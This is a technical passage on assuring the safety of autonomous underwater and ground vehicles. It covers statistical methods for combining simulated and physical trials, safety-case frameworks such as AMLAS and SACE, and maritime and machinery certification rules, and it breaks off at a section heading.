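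An assessor who already has good reason to trust a vehicle can manage with fewer trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious way of including that trust, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a belief, such as being 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent, and the method assumes the worst case that fits it. To claim a rate below 1 percent, the worst case is a 90 percent chance that the rate is exactly 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is just above 1 percent. After $n$ successes, the confidence in the claim is

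$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.999^n}{0.9 \times 0.999^n + 0.1 \times 0.99^n},$$

which reaches 95 percent after 83 trials. An assessor who was only 50 percent sure at the start would need 326, more than the 299 in the simple formula. The saving comes entirely from the initial belief, so that belief needs evidence of its own. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that careful development and verification can supply some of it, and simulated runs without failures can add more.

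Physical trials can also measure the more frequent events that lead up to a severe one. For example, a team can place a dummy behind a bush 300 times and count how often a UGV fails to detect it, then separately count how often the emergency stop acts too late. A fault tree can combine these rates into an estimate of how often the vehicle would hit a person, if the engineers also know how often the two failures happen together.

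## Combining simulated and physical results in one claim

A team that can run only 40 physical trials may be able to run thousands of simulated ones, but it should not simply pool the results. If a UGV fails in 6 of 40 physical trials and 160 of 2,000 simulated ones, pooling gives 166 failures in 2,040 trials, or 8.1 percent, which is almost exactly the simulated rate. The physical trials hardly affect the result, although only they involved the actual vehicle. A better approach is to use them to measure the simulator's error.

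### Correcting the simulator with matched trials

In a matched trial, engineers run the real vehicle once and then reproduce that run in the simulator, with the same starting point, route and conditions. For trial $i$, let $F_i$ be 1 if the real vehicle fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $G_i$ be the same for the simulated vehicle. With $n$ matched trials and $k$ further simulated runs, whose outcomes are $G'_j$, the estimated failure rate of the real vehicle is

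$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - G_i).$$

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second corrects it by the mean difference between real and simulated outcomes.

Suppose the simulated UGV also fails in 4 of the 6 trials in which the real one failed, and in no others. The difference is then 1 in two trials and 0 in the other 38, which makes the correction 5 percent. With 2,000 further simulated runs failing 8 percent of the time, the estimate is 13 percent. Its standard error is

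$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.05 - 0.05^2}{40}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The physical trials alone give 15 percent with a standard error of 5.6 points, and the team would need about 104 of them to match the precision of the combined estimate. More simulation would barely help. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would leave a standard error of 3.4 points, whereas 80 matched trials would bring it down to about 2.5.

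The matched trials have to come from the same operational profile as the additional simulated runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which evaluates robot arms, draws one set of environments and randomly chooses which of them get a real trial. If a UGV team instead held its matched trials only on dry days, it would measure the simulator's error on dry ground and apply that error to simulated runs in mud.

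When an operator intervenes, nobody sees whether the vehicle would have failed. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors can reconstruct the missing outcome from logs, but the reconstruction depends on a model. If the same simulator produces both the reconstruction and the matched run, the two will agree too often and the correction will be too small.

The standard error also understates the uncertainty, because the correction depends on only two trials. A cautious assessor can instead bound the real failure rate, which cannot exceed the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the real vehicle fails but the simulated one does not. Exact binomial limits on these two rates put the real failure rate below about 25 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The physical trials alone put it below about 27 percent, so adding the simulated results helps much less than the standard errors suggest.

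If nothing fails in 40 matched trials, real or simulated, the formula gives a correction of zero with a standard error of zero, as though the simulator were perfect. But the real failure rate could still be as high as 7 percent under the failure-free bound. Matched trials are therefore most useful for failures common enough to observe, or for graded measures such as the smallest distance to a pipe.

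### When the simulator fails in the wrong trials

The gain depends on whether the simulated vehicle fails in the same trials as the real one. Every row of the table has 6 real and 4 simulated failures in the 40 matched trials, and only the number of trials in which both vehicles fail differs. The plain estimate is 13 percent in every row.

| Shared failures | Correlation | Standard error, plain | Standard error, weighted |
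|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 0.56 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 0 | −0.14 | 7.9 | 5.6 |

With two or fewer shared failures, the plain method is worse than ignoring the simulator, which would give 5.6 points. The last column uses a remedy from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, who multiply all the simulated outcomes by a weight that shrinks as the correlation weakens. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

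$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. This is never larger than the variance from physical trials alone. In practice, the team has to estimate the weight from the same few trials, so a small loss is still possible.

Luo and colleagues found that the benefit of adding simulated results to real ones varied widely. For road cars at intersections, a simulator that rebuilt scenes from driving logs predicted the distance to the nearest vehicle with a correlation of 0.995. With 138 real events and 781 extra simulated ones, they matched the precision of 807 real events. For a four-legged robot told to walk at set speeds, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3 percent.

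They then used some of the 200 real trials to learn a correction to the simulator's predictions, which reduced the variance by about 6 percent. The paper equates this with running 38 percent more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6 percent more would have achieved the same reduction. The 38 percent figure appears to leave out the trials used to learn the correction.

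Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the matched method on a robot arm, using intervals that remain valid for small samples. With 60 matched trials, it saved more than 25 percent of the physical trials when the correlation was 0.72 and more than 20 percent when it was 0.59. It saved none when the correlation was −0.05. To raise the correlation, the team compared each real trial with the average of 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions, because a single simulated run can succeed or fail by chance.

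The simulated obstacle trials of the MRZR-D4 would not have made the estimated failure rate more precise. The real vehicle failed in 12 of 200 runs on gravel, and the simulated one never failed. The matched method would therefore give a failure rate of 6 percent, with the same standard error as the physical trials alone.

### Methods that do not need matched trials

Matching is hard at sea, where nobody knows the current at every point along the route. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid it by using simulators only to decide how to bet on the next real trial. For each candidate failure rate $\mu$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar. After each trial with outcome $y$ (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

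$$1 + \lambda\,(y - \mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is a stake chosen before the trial. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. The team therefore rejects any candidate against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. The rates that survive form the confidence interval.

Suppose the candidate failure rate is 20 percent and the simulations suggest a much lower rate. With a large stake of −1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and 17 successes in a row rule the candidate out. With a small stake of −0.2, it takes 77 successes in a row. An inaccurate simulator leads to poorly chosen stakes and wastes trials, but the guarantee still holds because only real outcomes change the wealth. The team can also check the interval after every trial and stop whenever it likes, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

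In most comparisons, this method gave the narrowest intervals. They were about half as wide as those of other methods on average, though only a tenth narrower with ten or fewer trials. The physical data came from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. Chen and Weng had no simulator for the last two and used made-up probability distributions, so those results are little evidence of the value of a good simulator.

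In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict real outcomes from available related data, such as simulations, earlier software versions or other sites. They then correct its average prediction using real trials of the current system that were not used to train it. In tests on driving and robot arms, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38 percent, which is equivalent to running about 60 percent more physical trials. A team that retrains its detector every month could use the method to get some value from old trials without counting them as trials of the new version.

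### Simulation as prior evidence

Simulation can also supply the initial belief that a Bayesian assessor updates with physical trials. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, show that for a common choice of prior, the updated rate is a weighted average of the initial belief and the observed rate. For trials, the corresponding formula is

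$$\hat p = \frac{n_0\,p_0 + f}{n_0 + n},$$

where $f$ is the number of failures in $n$ physical trials, $p_0$ is the rate expected beforehand, and $n_0$ is the number of physical trials that this expectation is worth.

If the simulated rate of 8 percent serves as $p_0$, the estimate and its uncertainty depend heavily on $n_0$. Counting the simulation as 40 physical trials gives an estimate of 11.5 percent with an uncertainty of 3.5 points. Counting it as 2,000 gives 8.1 percent and 0.6 points, which repeats the pooling mistake. The first result appears as precise as the one from matched trials because the assessor chose 40. If the simulator's rate is 5 points too low, half of that error remains in the first estimate.

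Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues deal with this by using ranges. If $n_0$ is between 10 and 40 and $p_0$ is between 8 and 16 percent, the estimate lies between 11.5 and 15.5 percent. They applied the method to a simulated AUV that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. After each failed cleaning attempt, the AUV updated the failure rate and recalculated whether another attempt would keep the risk of mission failure below 5 percent. The prior beliefs in their method come from experts or past missions, so the study did not test simulation as a source of prior evidence.

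Even a prior meant to express ignorance affects the result. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice, requires less driving than a flat prior because it puts more weight on rates near zero. An operator would need 300 failure-free hours with the flat prior, but 192 with Jeffreys', to claim fewer than one failure per 100 hours with 95 percent probability. An assessor should therefore fix the prior before the trials and report how the result changes under other priors.

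### Bounding the sim-to-real gap

A team can also assume a limit on how much worse the real vehicle performs than the simulated one, and hold the simulated one to a standard that is stricter by that amount. For failure rates, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) proves that if the real rate is at most $\alpha$ above the simulated one, adding $\alpha$ to the upper bound from simulation gives a valid upper bound for the real vehicle. To claim a real failure rate below 1 percent with an assumed gap of 0.5 percentage points, the team must show a simulated rate below 0.5 percent, which takes 598 failure-free simulated runs at 95 percent confidence. If the assumed gap is one percentage point or more, no number of simulated runs is enough.

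Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $\alpha$ may be hard, and they tested the method only in simulators. Measuring $\alpha$ with matched trials would take more physical trials than testing the vehicle directly. To show that the real vehicle fails and the simulated one succeeds in fewer than 0.5 percent of trials, testers would need 598 physical trials without such a case. That is twice as many as they would need to show directly that the real vehicle fails in fewer than 1 percent of trials.

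Measuring the gap between the vehicle's simulated and actual motion takes fewer trials, because every moment of a trial provides a measurement. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) compare the position a simple model predicts for the robot a fraction of a second ahead with its actual position. They then add random disturbances up to the size of the largest observed error to the simulator and test the controller in it. By the same arithmetic as the failure-free bound, 299 independent measurements give 95 percent confidence that the next error has at least a 99 percent chance of being no larger than the largest one observed.

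Controllers that passed this test steered small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot around obstacles without further tuning. Two weaknesses would matter more for an AUV:

- A 99 percent guarantee for each step is weak over a whole run. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of 100 steps stay within the limit is only 37 percent.
- Random disturbances partly cancel out, whereas a steady current pushes the vehicle the same way at every step.

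A single limit also has to cover the worst case, such as a sharp turn at full speed, which makes it too strict for gentle manoeuvres. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) lets the limit vary with the vehicle's state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, applied an earlier version to a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, but measured only the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. The gap between that simulator and a real Turtlebot would add to this. The gap can also change with the surroundings, as *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found for a walking robot, so a limit measured on gravel may not hold on mud.

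| Method | Role of the physical trials | What must be true | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched trials | Correct the simulated rate | Both sets of runs follow the same profile | Robot arm, road cars, four-legged robot |
| Betting | Supply all the evidence | Trials are independent draws from the profile | Humanoid, four-legged robot, wheeled robot with arm |
| Bayesian prior | Update an earlier belief | The belief has the right weight | Simulated AUV, with priors not taken from simulation |
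| Bound on the gap | Measure the largest error | The gap stays within the bound | Small wheeled robots, four-legged robot |

Nobody appears to have published a combined estimate of this kind for an AUV at sea or a full-size off-road UGV. Meltz and Guterman used simulation to predict the safety of a full-size UGV, but they compared the simulated and physical results rather than combining them. *ReSonAte* (2021) estimated the likelihood of a collision for a simulated underwater vehicle from 350 simulated scenarios and checked the estimate with more simulation.

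The closest underwater work concerns gliders, slow AUVs that move by changing their buoyancy. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) simulated missions using the starting points and goals of real voyages and the historical current forecasts. This is most of what a matched trial requires. But the simulation was based on the assumptions that the forecasts represented the currents well and that every file transfer succeeded, so it left out two likely reasons for a real glider to fail where a simulated one would not.

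### Three claims for one AUV

A claim about a vehicle should name the version, the task, the conditions, what counts as a failure, and the confidence. Suppose that an AUV running software version 3.2 inspects pipelines, and that coming within two metres of the pipe counts as a failure. It completes 3,000 simulated approaches, then 59 in a tank, then 299 at sea over 30 days, all without a failure. The strongest justified claims, each with 95 percent confidence, are:

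- **After simulation only:** In version 7 of the simulator, the simulated AUV with software 3.2 comes within two metres of an exposed pipe on fewer than one approach in 1,000, in visibility of 3 to 10 metres and currents up to 0.3 metres per second.
- **After the tank trials:** The real AUV with software 3.2 comes within two metres of an exposed section of pipe on fewer than 5 percent of approaches, in clear, still tank water.
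- **After the sea trials:** The real AUV with software 3.2 comes within two metres of the surveyed pipeline on fewer than 1 percent of approaches, in the visibility of 5 to 10 metres and currents up to 0.2 metres per second that occurred during the trials.

The failure rate in the second claim is 50 times higher than in the first, but the second claim is more useful to an operator because it is about the real vehicle. The third claim assumes that the approaches were independent. If approaches on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count days than approaches, and 30 days without a failure show only that failures occur on fewer than about 10 percent of days. The team also needs to measure distance with something other than the AUV's own sonar, because a sonar that doesn't detect the pipe would not detect the failure either.

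The simulator covered water with three metres of visibility, but the sea trials did not. The operator can still make a claim about such water if it states its assumption, for example that the real failure rate there is at most 2 percentage points above the simulated one. The operator can then claim a failure rate below 2.1 percent, and a reviewer knows which assumption to challenge.

### Claims that reach too far

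The first overreach is to infer a vehicle's failure rate from its detector's error rate, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. The studies of the simulated BlueROV2 and the physical Jackal evaluated detectors, so they support claims about how often a detector is wrong. Suppose the pipeline AUV's detector mislabels the pipe on 0.4 percent of approaches. If navigation errors bring the AUV too close on another 1 percent, the vehicle may fail more than three times as often as its detector. If a sonar alarm catches most of the detector's mistakes and navigation is good, the vehicle may fail less often than its detector.

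A claim can also become false when an operator moves the vehicle to another site. Suppose the AUV fails on 0.1 percent of approaches to exposed pipe and on 10 percent of approaches to silted pipe. At a site where 5 percent of the pipe is silted, it fails on 0.6 percent of approaches and has about a one-in-six chance of completing 299 approaches without a failure. If it does, the resulting claim that it fails on less than 1 percent of approaches would be true at that site. At a site where 30 percent of the pipe is silted, the same AUV fails on 3.1 percent of approaches.

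The operator could reweight the results if the failure rate on each kind of pipe were the same at both sites. But only about 15 of the 299 approaches would have involved silted pipe, and 15 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 18 percent on that kind of pipe. The operator needs more trials on silted pipe, preferably at the new site.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* studies a similar move for a road vehicle, from one city and software version to another. If the assessor is certain that the vehicle is at least as safe in the second setting, faultless driving in the first counts as evidence for both. If there is any doubt and the safety target is very strict, a very long faultless record in the first city can even increase the testing needed in the second, because a cautious assessor has to allow for the possibility that the first city was easier.

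What the software can do in an emergency depends on the vehicle type. A BlueROV2 can use its thrusters to stop and hover. A torpedo-shaped AUV steers with fins, which produce only a quarter of the force at half the speed, so slowing down near a pipe also makes it harder to turn away. Even if a detector works equally well on both vehicles, the AUV might have no safe response. Transfer between types can succeed, as when a policy trained on a simulated car drove the skid-steered Sabercat, but trials on the Sabercat were needed to establish that.

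### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies similar ideas to a whole test programme. It provides guidance rather than a directive for government teams that test military vehicles on land, in water, in the air and in space. The difficulties it lists include untestable requirements and "black box" components whose performance is unknown in untested scenarios. It also notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

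The guidebook recommends breaking the mission and system into parts, testing repeatedly, and accumulating evidence throughout the vehicle's life, including after the military has accepted it. For the pipeline AUV, a team might first find in simulation that cross-currents cause most failures. It would then run matched trials in a tank with a current, correct the simulator, and choose the sea trials that best test the corrected simulator's predictions. The guidebook also includes certification for particular tasks, which suits narrow claims like those above.

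Repeated testing can make a statistical claim less reliable if the team changes the software between rounds. Vincent and colleagues consider a team that tests several versions, computes a 95 percent upper bound on each one's failure rate and chooses the version with the lowest bound. With ten versions, confidence in the chosen bound can fall to 60 percent, because that version may have had lucky test results. To keep 95 percent confidence overall, the team needs 99.5 percent for each version, which raises the number of failure-free runs needed to claim a failure rate below 1 percent from 299 to 525. The team could instead choose a version first and then run new tests on it.

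The guidebook also recommends a mix of live, virtual and constructive testing. In the military's usual terms, a live test has real people operating real equipment, a virtual test has real people operating simulated equipment, and a constructive test has simulated people operating simulated equipment. A single trial can combine all three. For example, a real UGV might drive across a test range while an operator at a control station steers a simulated second vehicle, and software adds a simulated convoy to the map that both receive.

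Combining simulated and physical elements in one trial lets testers create traffic and dangers that would be unsafe to arrange with real vehicles, but each part of the trial supports a different claim. If software inserts a simulated pedestrian into the lidar data of a real UGV, the trial tests whether the vehicle brakes in time on real soil, but not whether the lidar would detect a real person in tall grass. The team would still need live trials with a dummy to test detection.

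## Safety cases, standards and approval

Someone approving an AUV for work beside a pipeline needs to know its failure rate and must also judge whether the team found the important hazards, whether the tests resembled the intended work, and what the vehicle will do in untested conditions. Engineers address these questions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The University of York has published AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a single learned component, and SACE, a method for the whole vehicle in its surroundings.

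### AMLAS, for one learned component

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a road-sign detector. The method has the same six stages as AMLAS-RL, and the table applies them to the pipeline AUV.

| Stage | What the team does | Pipeline AUV |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Links the component to a hazard of the vehicle | A missed pipe can bring the AUV within two metres of it |
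| 2. Requirements | Translates the vehicle's requirement into limits on the network | Wrong label on at most 0.4% of approaches; position error below half a metre |
| 3. Data | States what the data must contain, then collects and checks them | Exposed and partly buried pipe, in all permitted visibility |
| 4. Learning | Trains the network, tests it and records the choices made | Comparison of several detectors |
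| 5. Verification | Tests the network on inputs the developers have not seen | 748 new approaches |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the network inside the vehicle | Trials with the AUV's own cameras and computer |

An example from Paterson and colleagues shows why the first stage is needed. A car on a motorway identifies a sign correctly but misjudges its location, so it follows an instruction meant only for vehicles leaving at the junction. If the car stops abruptly, it may cause an accident. A pipe detector can likewise recognise the pipe but place it a metre too far away.

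The team can easily make errors in the second stage, where it has to show that its limits on the network are equivalent to the requirement on the vehicle. To keep the AUV two metres from the pipe, for example, the team has to limit the position error and the delay as well as the number of wrong labels, and state the conditions in which these limits must hold.

In the third stage, the team checks that the images are relevant to the task, cover the operating domain, have accurate labels, and include enough examples of rare conditions.

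If the network fails verification in murky water, the team may have to tighten its requirements for murky water and collect more images. The team should then also collect new verification images, because the developers have seen where the network failed on the old ones.

Each stage has an argument pattern, an outline with blanks for the details of a particular system. These patterns help teams that have never written a safety case, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

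### SACE, for the whole vehicle

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, begin with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They split this into one claim about operation inside the operating domain and another about operation outside it. Engineers support the two claims by working through eight stages, which for the pipeline AUV might look like this:

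1. Describe what the AUV decides for itself, its operating domain, and the scenarios it will meet there.
2. Look for hazardous scenarios by examining how the AUV interacts with its surroundings and what could follow from each of its decisions.
3. Write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the AUV must behave to keep those scenarios from causing harm. It might have to stay two metres from the pipe and slow down in poor visibility.
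4. Turn the concept into safety requirements.
5. Design the AUV in increasing detail, and justify the design at each level.
6. Look for hazardous failures that the design could introduce, such as a power fault that disables both camera and sonar.
7. Plan for operation outside the domain.
8. Verify that the AUV meets its requirements, and justify the choice of tests.

The seventh stage has no close equivalent for most conventional machines, because their operators notice when conditions become unsuitable. If visibility drops from five metres to three, the AUV itself has to detect that it has left its operating domain, switch to a strategy that minimises risk, and return to normal operation only when it is safe. The team must show that each step works. A visibility monitor that relies on the same camera as the detector would provide weak evidence.

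At each level of design, engineers either show directly that the design meets a requirement or pass the requirement down to the next level. When a requirement reaches a learned component, they switch from SACE to AMLAS.

SACE leaves out several things an approver needs. It relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", and it covers a single vehicle, not a cooperating group. It also covers only work done before deployment, although its top claim extends over the vehicle's whole life. The operator therefore has to supply a separate argument about maintenance, incidents and software updates.

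### One branch, from top claim to test result

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has different shapes for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions. The branch below uses the invented figures from the pipeline AUV's fault tree.

| Step in the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The AUV with software 3.2 is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life |
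| Claim inside the domain | It is sufficiently safe when inspecting exposed pipe in visibility of 5 to 10 metres |
| Claim about one hazard | It comes within two metres of the pipe on at most one mission in 1,000 |
| Claim about the detector | The detector mislabels the pipe on at most 0.4 percent of approaches |
| Evidence | No errors in 748 verification approaches, which gives 95 percent confidence |

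Every step down the tree depends on a further claim. The step from the hazard to the detector assumes 20 approaches per mission and a separate sonar alarm that fails on one approach in 100, independently of the detector. The last step assumes that the verification approaches resemble those the AUV will make in use.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call a reason for doubt a "defeater". An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, while a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false.

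Suppose a reviewer discovers that the verification images came from the same survey as the training images and show the same stretches of pipe. The detector may have learned only those stretches. The claim could still be true, but this undercuts it, because the 748 successes are now only weak evidence of how the detector performs on other pipe.

The team then tests the detector on 200 approaches along a different stretch and finds three errors. A detector that met the 0.4 percent limit would do this badly only about one time in 20, so the claim is now probably false. If the true error rate is 1.5 percent, the fault tree gives a risk per mission of

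$$0.0002 + 20 \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 0.0032,$$

which is more than three times the limit. The team could retrain the detector, restrict the AUV to the surveyed stretches, or build an alarm that fails on no more than about one approach in 375. Until it does one of these, nobody should approve the AUV on the strength of this branch.

### What teams have found in practice

Published accounts of either method on a real AUV or UGV are scarce. *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes a demonstrator designed around shared digital models. The safety team based its work on the same models and used SACE for the autonomous functions. King and Nair struggled to find real examples of either method, particularly in defence, and had to work out for themselves how to apply SACE. Approvers likewise have few earlier cases to compare a new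 one against.

In *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026) aligned the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. The requirements become stricter as people move from approving the system's decisions to supervising it. Murali used one hazard analysis for malfunctions and another for equipment deployed in unsuitable conditions. A detector needs the second because it may fail in murky water even when the camera is working perfectly. Murali's summary lists methods but no test results, so it is evidence that a naval supplier considers AMLAS usable, but it doesn't show that the cameras became safer.

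*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes a BlueROV that follows pipes or cables. The safety argument combines Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with bowtie diagrams, which place a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and safeguards in between. Difficulties included ocean currents, infrequent sensor updates and poor knowledge of how the vehicle would move. In another project, on a robot arm for catching space debris, hardware tests exposed problems with requirements that had seemed to be met in simulation.

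### Approval at sea

In the UK, the Defence Maritime Regulator registers military vessels, including uncrewed ones, and the Naval Authority can then certify them. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) explain in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* that the regulator ranks vessels by level of control, from 0 for a conventional crewed vessel to 5 for full autonomy. They expect most vehicles to move between levels during a mission, and recommend starting at a low level and relaxing restrictions as evidence accumulates.

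Introducing autonomy gradually is harder for autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) than for surface craft, because an AUV that loses contact when it dives is in effect fully autonomous until it surfaces, even on its first mission. Its team can still begin cautiously by limiting depth, range and time out of contact.

Bain (2025), in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*, describes three routes to a certificate for full autonomy, open to both surface and underwater vehicles:

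- On a cleared range, the vehicle may control itself while no other traffic is within three nautical miles, or while it keeps to a demonstrated closest distance. If neither condition holds, an operator must be able to take control.
- In shared water, the vehicle must show that it can detect uncharted objects at an adequate range or work out how close they will come. Its detection range should match that of a person at the main steering position of an equivalent crewed vessel.
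- An independent organisation tests the vehicle's collision avoidance in a simulated environment and reports on it. The report may limit where and when the vehicle can operate.

The routes fit surface craft better than submerged AUVs. An operator can't take over an AUV that is out of contact, and what a lookout can see from a bridge is a poor standard for judging whether an AUV can detect a pipe on the seabed. The third route allows the most freedom but depends on how realistic the simulator is. By mid-2025 the Naval Authority had certified more than 50 uncrewed boats for remote control, which is one degree below full autonomy.

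Class societies, the private organisations that set technical rules for ships and inspect them, have also extended their rules to underwater vehicles. Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) applies to autonomous and remotely controlled vehicles on or below the surface, except underwater vehicles tethered to a ship. It does not cover risks from mission-specific equipment. This exclusion needs care on an inspection AUV because the same sonar may both survey a pipe and keep the vehicle away from it.

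According to Lloyd's Register's *Trust in autonomy* (2026), BAE Systems is taking its extra-large AUV, Herne, through certification under this code. Herne must also meet Lloyd's Register's detailed rules for submersibles, and its control software is being assessed separately. In April 2026 Lloyd's Register expected Herne to be the first AUV of its size to complete the process. The Australian navy's rules for uncrewed vessels have a separate section for AUVs (Australian Department of Defence, *Division 5 Section 0 Chapter 01 General Requirements Part 1*, 2024).

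The International Maritime Organization's new code for autonomous ships does not cover submersibles. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* says the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code. The US Coast Guard gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage. Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives 2032 as the expected year for a mandatory version. The MASG Council, a UK industry body, has asked for national legislation that covers underwater vehicles.

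### Rules on land

The simplest way to protect people from a UGV is to keep them apart, as mines can do. The international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, ISO 17757, relies heavily on operating zones with controlled access. Restricting access makes it less likely that someone will be injured because a detector missed them. The safety case then depends on gates, permits and the tracking of people and crewed vehicles, which engineers can assess with established methods.

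Farm fields are harder to close off, so the corresponding standard for agricultural machinery, ISO 18497, covers obstacle detection systems as well as operating zones. A draft of an earlier edition defined a barrel-shaped test obstacle for machines to detect. In 2016 Steen, Christiansen and colleagues trained a network that detected the barrel reliably in crops but did not detect people. A test object that works for a laser scanner can be useless for a network, which may learn to detect only that object.

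The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. If a safety function has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body in approving it. The machine must also stay within the limits of its risk assessment as it learns. It is less clear how the wording applies to a detector that developers train once and then freeze, because its behaviour is learned but does not evolve in service. A manufacturer would be wise to ask an assessment body about this early. The regulation excludes machinery designed specifically for military use, so it would cover an autonomous dump truck but not an army supply robot.

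### Integrity levels or arguments case by case

Many industries base safety approval on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers assess the risk and assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one vehicle. For software, the standard therefore relies on prescribed methods of design, review and testing. Many of these methods assume written requirements and readable code, which a trained neural network lacks.

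ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, explains how engineers might use AI alongside IEC 61508. It first sorts AI by how a system uses it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on an AUV |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, able to decide automatically | Detector that makes the AUV turn away |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, unable to decide automatically | Detector that warns an operator |
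| B1, B2 | Used only during development | Tool that searches simulated runs for failures |
| C | Outside the safety function, with possible indirect effects | Survey planner that chooses a busier route |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Sorting of pictures after the mission |

It then assigns the technology to a class. Engineers can develop and review Class 1 systems entirely under existing standards. Class 2 systems need additional methods, and no methods yet exist that would reduce the risk of Class 3 systems enough. Barker and colleagues put an image-recognition network for a fully autonomous vessel in level A1 and Class 2, provided that it does not learn at sea and that radar provides a second source of information. A controller that keeps learning in open water would be in Class 3. Its designers could bring it into a lower class by stopping it from learning in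 service, having simpler software check its decisions, or adding a fallback.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements. UK defence projects must follow JSP 936, a 2024 policy on dependable AI. Barker and colleagues describe its requirements on governance, ethics and safety as high-level, and find that detailed methods for assessing individual AI components are still underdeveloped.

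Barker and colleagues want the industry to adapt integrity-level standards and rely less on separate arguments for each vehicle. Shared methods and acceptance criteria would make approvals easier to audit and compare. They also think that AMLAS is not yet suited to the highest integrity levels. Lloyd's Register, by contrast, says that naval vehicles, which range from slow survey craft to boats faster than 50 knots, need rules tailored case by case. Bain also says that flexible rules have made it possible to certify new kinds of boats, but admits that teams have sometimes chosen unusual combinations of standards, which then need closer risk assessment.

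The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Barker and colleagues still want a safety case and see the standards as a source of evidence for it. Their example shows why the standards cannot replace the safety argument. It lists what a team should specify (the quantity of data, the range of weather, the labelling rules and the minimum number of labellers) but gives no figures for a particular vehicle. The Class 2 rating also assumes that the second sensor helps when the first fails, and it would not reveal that silt can make both sensors fail.

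Developers can sensibly apply IEC 61508 to the parts that suit it, such as the emergency stop, the alarm logic and the fallback, and make a separate safety argument for the detector. Approval depends less on the detector when the conventional parts can control more of the risk.

### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

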